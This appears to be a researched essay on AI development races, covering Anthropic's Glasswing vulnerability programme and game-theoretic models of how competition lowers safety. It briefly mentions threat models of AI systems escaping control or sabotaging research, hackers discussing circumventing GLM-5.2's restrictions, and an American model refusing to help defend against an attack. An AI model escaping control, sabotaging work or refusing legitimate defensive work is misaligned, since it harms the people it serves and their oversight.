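Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Delaying the release of open models gives defenders more time, but it weakens the restraint on the leader, which goes without an equal for longer. Forecasting a capability earlier also gives defenders more time and doesn't affect the leader's position. If evaluators could see a capability coming six months before the leader had it, and the lag was four months, defenders would have ten months to prepare, while the leader would still be unmatched for only four.

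Those extra months are less useful than months with access to the model. Before anyone has built the dangerous model, a hospital can learn to install updates faster, but it can't use the model to search its software for flaws. Toner also concedes that the buffer could be too short. AI might improve so fast that several threats arrive together, or someone might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She limits the argument to misuse by people and doubts that adaptation would help as much against AI systems that escape human control.

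### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The largest attempt so far to use such a buffer began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), reports that the company was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine those into a complete one, rather than its skill at finding the flaws.

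AISI, the British government's testing body, confirmed in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones, especially at attacks with many steps. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Since GPT-5.5 was on general sale, the partners' advantage over other defenders may have been smaller than the restrictions suggested.

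Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used the head start to fix 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports.

Progress was much slower in open-source projects, many of which depend on a few overworked maintainers. Coopersmith (2026) quoted Anthropic's public count for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the company updated the count in November (Anthropic, 2026).

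| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number still unpatched nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those reports were recent and others may be mistaken, so the real backlog of dangerous flaws is smaller. At those rates, a longer lag still would not have cleared the backlog. More people to check reports and write fixes would have helped more. Anthropic had said in May that human capacity was the bottleneck, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

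VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts even fewer fixes, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the figure of 629 is higher because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone.

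VulnCheck's point about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine applies only to the 6,376 that outside firms had checked, about a sixth of the total. Nearly 5,000 unchecked reports later went to projects that had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

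VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that the danger was overstated, as VulnCheck infers, or that the head start worked and defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. Nobody can tell which without knowing what attackers would have found for themselves.

Anthropic restricted models of this class only briefly. It said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse, and in June it put Fable 5 on general sale with new safeguards. When GLM-5.3 followed in August, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were probably still unpatched, since most were unpatched even in November.

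### Who gains more from equal models

In July, an American model refused to help Hugging Face fight off an attack, but GLM-5.2 helped. This supports the open letter's claim that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

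Attackers also value this freedom. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions. These discussions show interest but are weak evidence of damage.

The letter's argument works best once attackers already have the capability. Before then, publishing a model gives it to attackers and defenders alike, whereas a programme like Glasswing can give selected defenders a better model than the attackers have. The weakness of such a programme is that someone has to choose the defenders. A small foreign hospital is unlikely to be on the list, and Anthropic's foreign partners lost access to Mythos 5 in June by order of the US government.

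Mozilla is optimistic because it believes software contains a limited number of flaws. Attackers used to gain by spending months looking for one that defenders had missed. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can remove them first, according to the argument quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can write fixes and get them to users quickly (Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). Mozilla does this much better than most open-source projects, and many devices rarely receive updates at all.

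Biology has no equivalent of a software update. Amodei fears that it will favour attackers because defences take so long to develop. In the reply that Anthropic published, he estimated several years even in the best case. If he is right, a lag of four or even twelve months would be too short, and governments would have to start preparing before the dangerous model existed. Toner thought in 2025 that they should already be preparing, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

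The evidence is much stronger for browser security than for biology. Researchers have measured what models can do to real browsers and counted the fixes that followed. Amodei's claim about biology is a forecast. He presented it as at least as likely as the signatories' view and said tests before release would settle the question. Such tests can show whether a model would help someone make a virus, but not how quickly a country would detect an outbreak or distribute a vaccine.

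## Race models in which a close rival lowers safety

Bostrom helped to put the acceleration argument into equations four years before his paper on openness. He and later researchers used game theory to work out how much safety a developer would give up to stay ahead. In this kind of model, researchers specify each competitor's goals and options, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. The results depend heavily on a few assumptions, above all that one competitor takes the whole prize and that more safety always means slower development.

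### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

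A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the same model to companies, suggests that a company might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because the first mover's advantage may be small, or because the disaster may damage an economy that the company also depends on.

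Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability of about s − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team expects s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

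s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is greater than 1.

A leader with a lead of 1 can take every precaution and still tie with a rival that takes none. If taking every precaution would take ten months, a one-month lead is 0.1 and a six-month lead is 0.6.

| Lead over the second team | Disaster risk if e = 1 | Disaster risk if e = 0.5 |
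|---|---|---|
| 1 month (Δ = 0.1) | 90% | 80% |
| 6 months (Δ = 0.6) | 40% | 0% |

The ten months are invented, so the percentages don't measure the risk from real labs. But in the formula, only the second team limits the leader's safety, and teams further back have no effect. If OpenAI were one month behind Anthropic and Moonshot six, removing Moonshot would not change the risk, while removing every rival between Anthropic and Moonshot would cut it from 90% to 40% at e = 1. This supports the idea that most of the pressure to rush comes from competition among the leading labs, at least when they can see where they all stand.

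### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over many possible races by assuming that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability matter much more than the speed a team could gain by skipping precautions. The gap between the best two of n teams averages µ/(n + 1), so it falls from µ/3 with two teams to µ/6 with five. Under full information, adding teams is dangerous because it tends to give the leader a closer rival.

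The danger grows for a different reason if the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They then all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. The team also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if it wins, which costs it ε/n on average. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, and so

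s = µ / (en), up to a maximum of 1.

Each team suffers from its own carelessness half the time when there are two teams and a tenth of the time when there are ten, but a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the same amount in both cases.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams are then more careful than weak ones. At e = 1, a team with capability x chooses safety x/n, up to 1. The paper's formulas give these disaster risks at e = 1:

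| What teams know | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, but at µ = 10 it lowers the risk if teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two. If teams also know each other's capabilities, even a very strong leader takes risks when the second team is just as strong.

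Information about capability never makes the teams safer than having none, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity (e). At e = 1, knowing everyone's is at least as dangerous as knowing only their own. But with two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 67% if they know everyone's capability and 78% if they know only their own.

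The paper recommends merging teams, building trust between them and favouring research approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time. It also suggests that hostile teams might be better off keeping their progress secret, though it notes that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

### When the stronger competitor can lose

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. A tiny cut in safety can therefore decide the whole race between two equal teams, which is why they end up taking no precautions at all. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, consider this too strong an assumption, because research also depends on luck. They study two states and give the one with the lower score some chance of winning. If state i's score is kᵢ and state j's is kⱼ, state i wins with probability

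1 / (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))).

The number m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows, the result approaches that of the earlier model, in which the higher score always wins.

When two states are equally capable and know it, the equilibrium is s = 2/(me), capped at 1. The table shows the results for e = 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a score 0.1 higher wins | Safety of two equal rivals | Disaster risk |
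|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 | 90% |

A close rival is therefore dangerous only if a small advantage is likely to decide the race. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, races are less decisive when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and more decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one. Frontier labs have made much of their progress by enlarging and refining the same kind of model, which suggests a fairly decisive race. If the next large advance needs a new idea, the race may be less decisive than it looks.

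Luck also changes the effect of information. Competitors who learn one another's capabilities may find that they are far apart. Both can then be more careful, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead has little to fear. If they find that they are close, they cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the added caution outweighs the cuts unless the race is highly decisive. In most of their cases, safety is higher when everyone's capability is public than when each competitor knows only its own.

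During the Manhattan Project, the US government put development ahead of safety partly because it didn't know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay while the scientists did more calculations and tests. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

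Frontier labs know much less about their rivals' internal models than about the released ones. A policy that requires labs to disclose their internal capabilities could therefore reduce the pressure to rush if the internal models are further apart than the released ones, or increase it if they are nearly level.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's safety matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety becomes a public good. Each competitor bears the burden of its own precautions but everyone benefits from them, so each is tempted to rely on the others. Distant followers also matter again, because a lab six months behind may have no influence on the leader's choices and still release a system that harms everybody.

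A wide gap isn't always safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that a trailing state will not use a risky technology before catching up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state that sees its enemy's victory as a catastrophe may gamble on an unsafe system because it can't win a careful race. This reasoning fits governments better than companies, since a lab that loses its lead can still sell its products or be acquired.

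### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms choose how to divide limited resources between speed and safety, instead of having a fixed capability. Spending more on speed helps a firm reach AGI sooner and improves its chance of being first, but leaves less for reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

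In the model's first case, the industry's total resources stay fixed but are divided among more firms. The industry then spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. A firm with many rivals has less reason to slow down, because a delay is more likely to let one of them win. This result doesn't depend on any firm becoming more reckless by nature or on more money entering the race.

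Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a catastrophe costs every firm 200. With three firms, let the chance of catastrophe be 10%. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it expects

(1/3 × 0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 200) = 10.

With six firms, more of the resources go into speed. If that raises the chance of catastrophe to 40%, each expects

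(1/6 × 0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 200) = −70.

Even a firm certain to win would expect a payoff of 60 − 80 = −20. But firms stay in the race because a firm that quits while the other five continue with the same risk expects −80, since it still faces the catastrophe and has given up its chance of the prize. Dziuda writes in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

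That reasoning may explain why some executives warn that AI could be catastrophic while spending billions to build it. They might sincerely prefer that nobody raced but refuse to stop alone, and so might support rules that bind the whole industry. But an executive who exaggerates the danger, or who hopes regulation will hurt smaller rivals, might act the same way, so this behaviour is weak evidence that the industry has passed the critical number.

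*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter a race to deploy if it would hurt every player equally, whoever caused it. Each player expects the same harm whether it deploys now or waits, so the harm cancels out of the decision. The cancellation is exact only if the player's decision doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. A lab that could make the world noticeably safer by waiting would have a reason to wait.

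Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous if there are more. The Harris School's article attributes the gain in safety to well-funded firms being able to afford more safety work alongside faster development. This doesn't explain why they would spend the money this way only when there are few of them.

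A likely explanation is that each firm compares winning today with letting the race continue, and extra resources bring the end of the race closer. With few firms, the end is good for each of them on average, so a sooner end makes not winning today less bad, and a firm can be more careful. With many firms, the end is bad on average, so a sooner end makes continuing the race look worse, and each firm accepts a more dangerous victory rather than risk a rival winning.

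A much simpler race with invented numbers behaves the same way. Each firm puts a share x of its resources into speed. Its chance of finishing at any moment is proportional to the amount it puts into speed, and if it finishes first, the chance of catastrophe is x². Each firm's loss from a catastrophe equals the prize's value to the winner, and firms care less about outcomes further in the future. The critical number of firms is then five. Going from very scarce to very plentiful resources lowers the chance of catastrophe from 17% to 11% with two firms, but raises it from 17% to 18% with ten.

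Limits on chips could therefore make a race between a few labs slower but less safe, because the labs would cut back on safety. The paper finds merit in reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which conflicts with the restraint argument for having many suppliers. Nobody has measured the values that determine the critical number, so a government cannot use the model to work out whether today's small number of leading labs is above or below it.

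In the 2026 model, when a firm convincingly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too. They have less reason to hurry if the firm that might beat them is careful. This result is more encouraging than anything in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader that takes more precautions than its lead allows loses to the second team.

These conclusions depend on the assumptions that the race has a single finishing line, that the first lab to cross it gets a very large reward, and that every dollar spent on safety reduces the budget for speed. A lab whose research made its models both safer and more capable would avoid part of this trade-off.

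### Releasing early or waiting for a rival to go first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study the release of a product rather than the race to develop it. Two companies each have a finished AI system that may be unsafe. Each can release its system now, or test it privately and decide later. A release reveals whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. A company that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival joins later.

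Suppose the private test is perfect, so waiting for it reveals everything a release would. Each product has a 70% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 100 per period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 50. A company that releases now without a rival expects 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5 in the first period. If two companies release now, they share the market and the liability, so each expects −2.5. Their combined earnings would be highest if both waited for the test.

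But the company that releases first keeps 70% of the market later instead of 50%, a gain of 20 percentage points. It gets this gain only if both products turn out to be safe, because otherwise it has either nothing to sell or no rival to hold off. The companies' choices then depend on how similar their technology is.

| Similarity of the two systems' risks | Chance both are safe | Expected gain from going first | Result |
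|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 9% | 1.8 | Both wait |
| Halfway between | 19.5% | 3.9 | Both wait or both rush |
| Identical | 30% | 6 | Both rush |

With identical technology, the expected gain of 6 exceeds the loss of 5 from releasing alone, so both companies rush regardless of what they expect the other to do. With unrelated technology, the gain is smaller than the 2.5 a company loses when its rival also rushes, so neither rushes. In the middle case, a company rushes only if it expects its rival to. The paper calls this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both companies would have been better off waiting.

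When rivals use similar technology, a company whose product is safe can expect its rival's product to be safe too, so it has more reason to secure customers early. AI companies already share much of their technology, partly through published research and distillation. By this reasoning, the sharing that keeps followers close also makes premature release more likely, in addition to creating the shared flaws that worried Bostrom.

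Similarity can also have the opposite effect. If the private test is unreliable, a rival's release is the best test available, and a company may wait to see what happens. Suppose the two products have identical risks and a 60% chance of being unsafe. A safe product again earns 100 per period, an unsafe one costs 100, the first mover keeps 60% of the market, and the test catches three-quarters of unsafe products. Each company then expects the following profit over both periods:

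| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases now | 10 | 4 |
| Company waits | 16 | 7 |

Each company does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and earn 7, although they would each earn 10 if both released now. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for the companies' joint profits. If the companies would have to pay for only a small part of the harm an unsafe release would do to the public, the delay may be good for everyone else.

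Competition distorts the release decision most when the danger is moderate, and the level of danger helps determine whether companies rush or wait too long. When an unsafe product costs its maker as much as a safe one earns in a period, and the first mover keeps 75% of the market, a harmful rush can occur if the chance of a product being unsafe is between 50% and 60%. Between 60% and about 73%, companies may wait too long for their own good. Above that, neither company releases in the first period, whether they compete or cooperate.

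The authors propose making companies liable for enough of the harm to balance the customer benefits they can't charge for. That corrects the industry's overall incentives, but a company could still gain by releasing before its rival, so they think direct regulation of risky releases may be necessary.

This model applies even when a late entrant can still win part of the market, such as the 30% in the first example. It assumes that harm stops when the company withdraws the product. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but false for open weights and for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. If a release is irreversible, the company can't limit its losses by learning from early use, which removes one reason to release early.

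### If the runner-up earns something or safety pays for itself

Several labs sell frontier models at the same time, so the commercial prize is not all or nothing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, sharing the prize makes the leader choose more safety, but not much more when rivals are very close. The runner-up gets 1 − e when another team succeeds, so a larger consolation prize means a lower e. If the winner takes 70% of a market and the runner-up 30%, the runner-up earns about 43% as much, and e is 0.57. If complete precautions take ten months and the leader is one month ahead, it would choose safety of 0.1/0.57, or about 0.18, instead of the 0.1 it would choose if the runner-up got nothing. It would choose complete safety only if the runner-up earned at least 90% as much as the winner.

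The cost of safety matters in the same way. Suppose a share b of the time a lab spends on precautions comes back as a better product, so safety costs only (1 − b)s of its score. Repeating the derivation gives

s = Δ / (e(1 − b)).

At e = 1, the same leader doubles its safety from 0.1 to 0.2 if it recovers half the cost, and takes complete precautions if it recovers 90%. Labs probably do recover much of the cost of some safety work. Businesses want models that follow instructions and don't delete their files, so a lab that makes its models more reliable can expect to sell more. A lab recovers much less from a month spent waiting for outside testers, and a filter that also blocks harmless requests can drive customers away, as some users' complaints about the restored Fable 5 suggest. The race models are therefore more convincing about delays and restrictions than about work that customers would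 pay for anyway.

These models also treat the race as a one-time event. Real labs release a new model every few months, can recover after losing the lead, and can see whether their rivals kept earlier promises. A lab that expects to compete again next year has more to lose from a disaster now and more ways to respond to a rival's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) instead model firms over time, with a shared and continuing risk of catastrophe.

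## Models in which rivals share the danger

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh describe a competition with no finish line. Two firms earn ongoing profits and can change their speed at any time, but a catastrophe caused by either would permanently end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh work out when such firms would choose pacing without a government forcing them to. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can catch up.

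### Two firms and a moving threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability, A, rises at that speed. If time is measured in months, a firm adds one unit of capability in a month of racing.

The safety threshold, X, is the highest capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can change. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above it:

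D = max(A₁, A₂) − X.

The hazard, λ, is the rate at which a catastrophe may occur, given that none has occurred yet. It is zero while both firms are at or below the threshold. Above the threshold,

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D),

where λ₀ is a jump in danger at the threshold and φ(D) is any further danger that comes with distance. A pause above the threshold does not end the danger at once, because the existing system stays unsafe until X catches up.

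Until a catastrophe happens, the profit of firm i, competing with firm j, is

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where α is greater than β and both are positive. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If both advance equally, both earn more. Each firm adds up its future profits, multiplying the profit at time t by e^(−rt), because it values later money less, and by the probability that no catastrophe has happened by then.

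### When the firms race and when they hold back

The simplest case has a constant hazard λ everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the firms are level and exactly on it. If they pace together at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. If they race together, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they face the hazard. As multiples of today's monthly profit, the two futures are worth

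pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), so that the hazard outweighs the extra growth.

The other important case is a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the safe speed, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard. Its rival's progress hurts it equally either way, so the leader gains by slowing down alone if λ > (1 − g)α.

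These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. The last column uses invented monthly values of α = 4%, β = 2%, r = 3% and g = 0.5.

| Equilibrium | Condition | Hazard in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 1% a month |
| Either racing or pacing | Between the two cutoffs | 1% to 2% a month |
| Only pacing | λ > (1 − g)α | Above 2% a month |

If the hazard changes with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ in these conditions with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the changing hazard.

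A hazard in the lowest region is low only compared with the profits from speed. With a hazard of 0.5% a month, two firms that race for ten years have a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe.

In the middle region, the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. At a hazard of 1.5% a month, pacing is worth 50 months of today's profit to each firm and racing only 40, so both prefer to pace. But a firm that expects its rival to race forever does better by racing too. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down until such a rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 times its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 from racing all along.

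Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, which gives safety research a second benefit in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.5% and 1%, so a hazard of 1.5% moves from the middle region to the one with only pacing. Greater danger also favours pacing, and so does greater patience if the hazard grows with distance.

### What the leader does while a follower catches up

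In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader decides whether to let it. A leader at the threshold can move at the safe speed while the gap closes, and one above it can pause until safety or its rival catches up. If the hazard grows with distance, the leader may do better to race a little further before pausing.

Suppose the hazard is 1.5% a month and the leader is on the threshold, with a lead equal to four months of racing progress. The gap closes by half a month of racing progress each month, so the follower needs eight months to catch up. During that time the leader's profits stay flat, because its own progress adds 2% a month and the follower's progress takes 2% away. Afterwards both firms pace, and their profits grow at 1% a month with no danger. The leader values this path at about 46 months of today's profit, against 40 for racing forever,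 so it lets the follower catch up.

With a follower 20 months of racing behind, the same path is worth only 38, and the leader keeps racing. The break-even gap in this example is about 15 months. Close followers therefore make the leader more willing to hold back, the opposite of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that model, a follower that overtakes the leader takes the prize, whereas here a follower that draws level starts to pace too, so a smaller gap means both labs are pacing sooner. The result depends entirely on the leader's confidence that the follower will slow down once it is level. If the hazard is above 2% a month, a leader on the threshold paces no matter how far behind the follower is.

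Pacing can also come too late. Two equally advanced firms that are already above the threshold remain exposed to the hazard while they wait for safety to catch up. In the example, they pause if they are above the threshold by less than about five months' worth of racing, which means a wait of up to ten months. If they are further above it, they prefer to race forever.

### Why hidden progress undermines restraint

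Firms can also sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. The threat works only if each firm can see when the other has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay of L months between developing a model internally and deploying it. A firm that cheats can race for L months before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival races from then on. A longer delay increases the gain from cheating.

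With the same invented numbers, pacing can hold at a hazard of 1.5% a month if the delay is no more than about 31 months. At 1.1%, just inside the middle region, the limit is about five months. Above 2%, pacing can hold at any delay because a secret lead is not worth the danger. Racing remains a possible equilibrium at every delay.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the lab. Firms that make repeated decisions can use this information to enforce a promise. It never made the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* safer, because each team chose only once and could use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice.

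This version assumes that an internal model creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. That looks doubtful for AI, because a lab's internal model could escape or sabotage research long before customers see it. Counting that danger would probably make cheating less tempting, since the cheater would face the risk immediately but still have to wait for the profit.

Better monitoring can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart after stopping and that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. If news travels very slowly, the firms may race until catastrophe is certain. If it travels quickly enough, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. Faster news makes waiting for that confirmation more attractive. When the firms are moderately confident that a rival would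 stop at some point, a small improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and a larger improvement can restore it.

### What a month of delay costs a racing lab

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds a commercial prize to the shared danger. In Gan's model, N identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

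Some of the danger comes from using capable models, and some from training stronger ones. Safety knowledge grows each month and reduces both dangers. A slower lab therefore reaches each level of capability better prepared, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level.

The balance of these effects is V, the value of a month. It is the amount by which one more month of delay by every lab would lower the total hazard, added up over the takeoff period. In Gan's baseline, V is higher when labs go faster. The other symbols are:

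- r, the rate at which labs discount the future, 0.25% a month;
- κ, the effect of a head start on the odds of winning the prize, 0.075 a month, so that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5;
- π, the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, which is one half with three labs.

Suppose all the labs are level and one considers delaying by another month. Its own work causes one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the delay lowers the total by V/N. Waiting costs it r. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which is 1/N, by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). As a share of everything the lab expects to gain, that loss is κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts the delay if

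V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition at which racing labs settle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, a month's delay lowers a lab's 33.3% chance of the prize by 1.7 percentage points, or 5% of that chance. The prize is half of what the lab has at stake, so the lab loses 2.5% of its total stake, plus 0.25% for waiting. It gets only a third of the benefit of a full industry delay, so to break even it needs V to be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3% a month.

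A common rule is a limit that binds every lab at once. If all the labs delay together, they get the whole of V and nobody's odds change. The only cost is waiting, so the rule that is best for the labs jointly slows them until

V = r,

or 0.25% a month. Racing labs therefore reject any delay that saves less than 33 times as much hazard as the common rule would require.

If three racing labs together have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, a month's delay by all three would lower it to about 73%. If only one lab delayed, the chance would fall to about 74.3%, and that lab would bear the whole commercial cost.

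### More labs, more danger

Gan calculates how fast labs would go, and how likely a catastrophe would be, for different numbers of labs.

| Scenario | V at which labs settle | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0% a month | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
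| Four labs racing | 10.6% a month, out of reach | 95%, the maximum | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% a month | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A fifth lab makes no difference to the last three columns, since four labs already spend all they can on research.

The common rule nearly stops capability research at first. Labs still reach the end of the takeoff period because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months however they use it. After 69 months they would have nearly 3,000 times as much, and 0.06% of that is more than all the computing power they started with. If a common rule could delay the end by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

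None of these percentages is an estimate of the real danger. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of policy proposals that gave them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that three racing labs would use half their computing power for capability research, then chose κ to produce that behaviour. The whole row for three racing labs is therefore an input. The model calculates only how that race would change with fewer labs, more labs or a common rule.

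Gan's results change considerably if the race is less dangerous. If three racing labs face a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the labs settle at a V of 1.7% a month instead of 8.3%. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would make labs use more than half their computing power for research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5–10%, though the survey questions were not about a full-speed takeoff.

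The size of the danger also affects which incentive matters more. In the 75% case, if being early no longer helped a lab win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%. If each lab instead counted all the hazard from its own research, the chance would fall only to 33%. In the 25% case, making labs count all their own hazard lowers the chance more than removing the advantage of being early. A government choosing between weakening the commercial race and making labs liable for the danger they create would therefore need to know how large the danger is.

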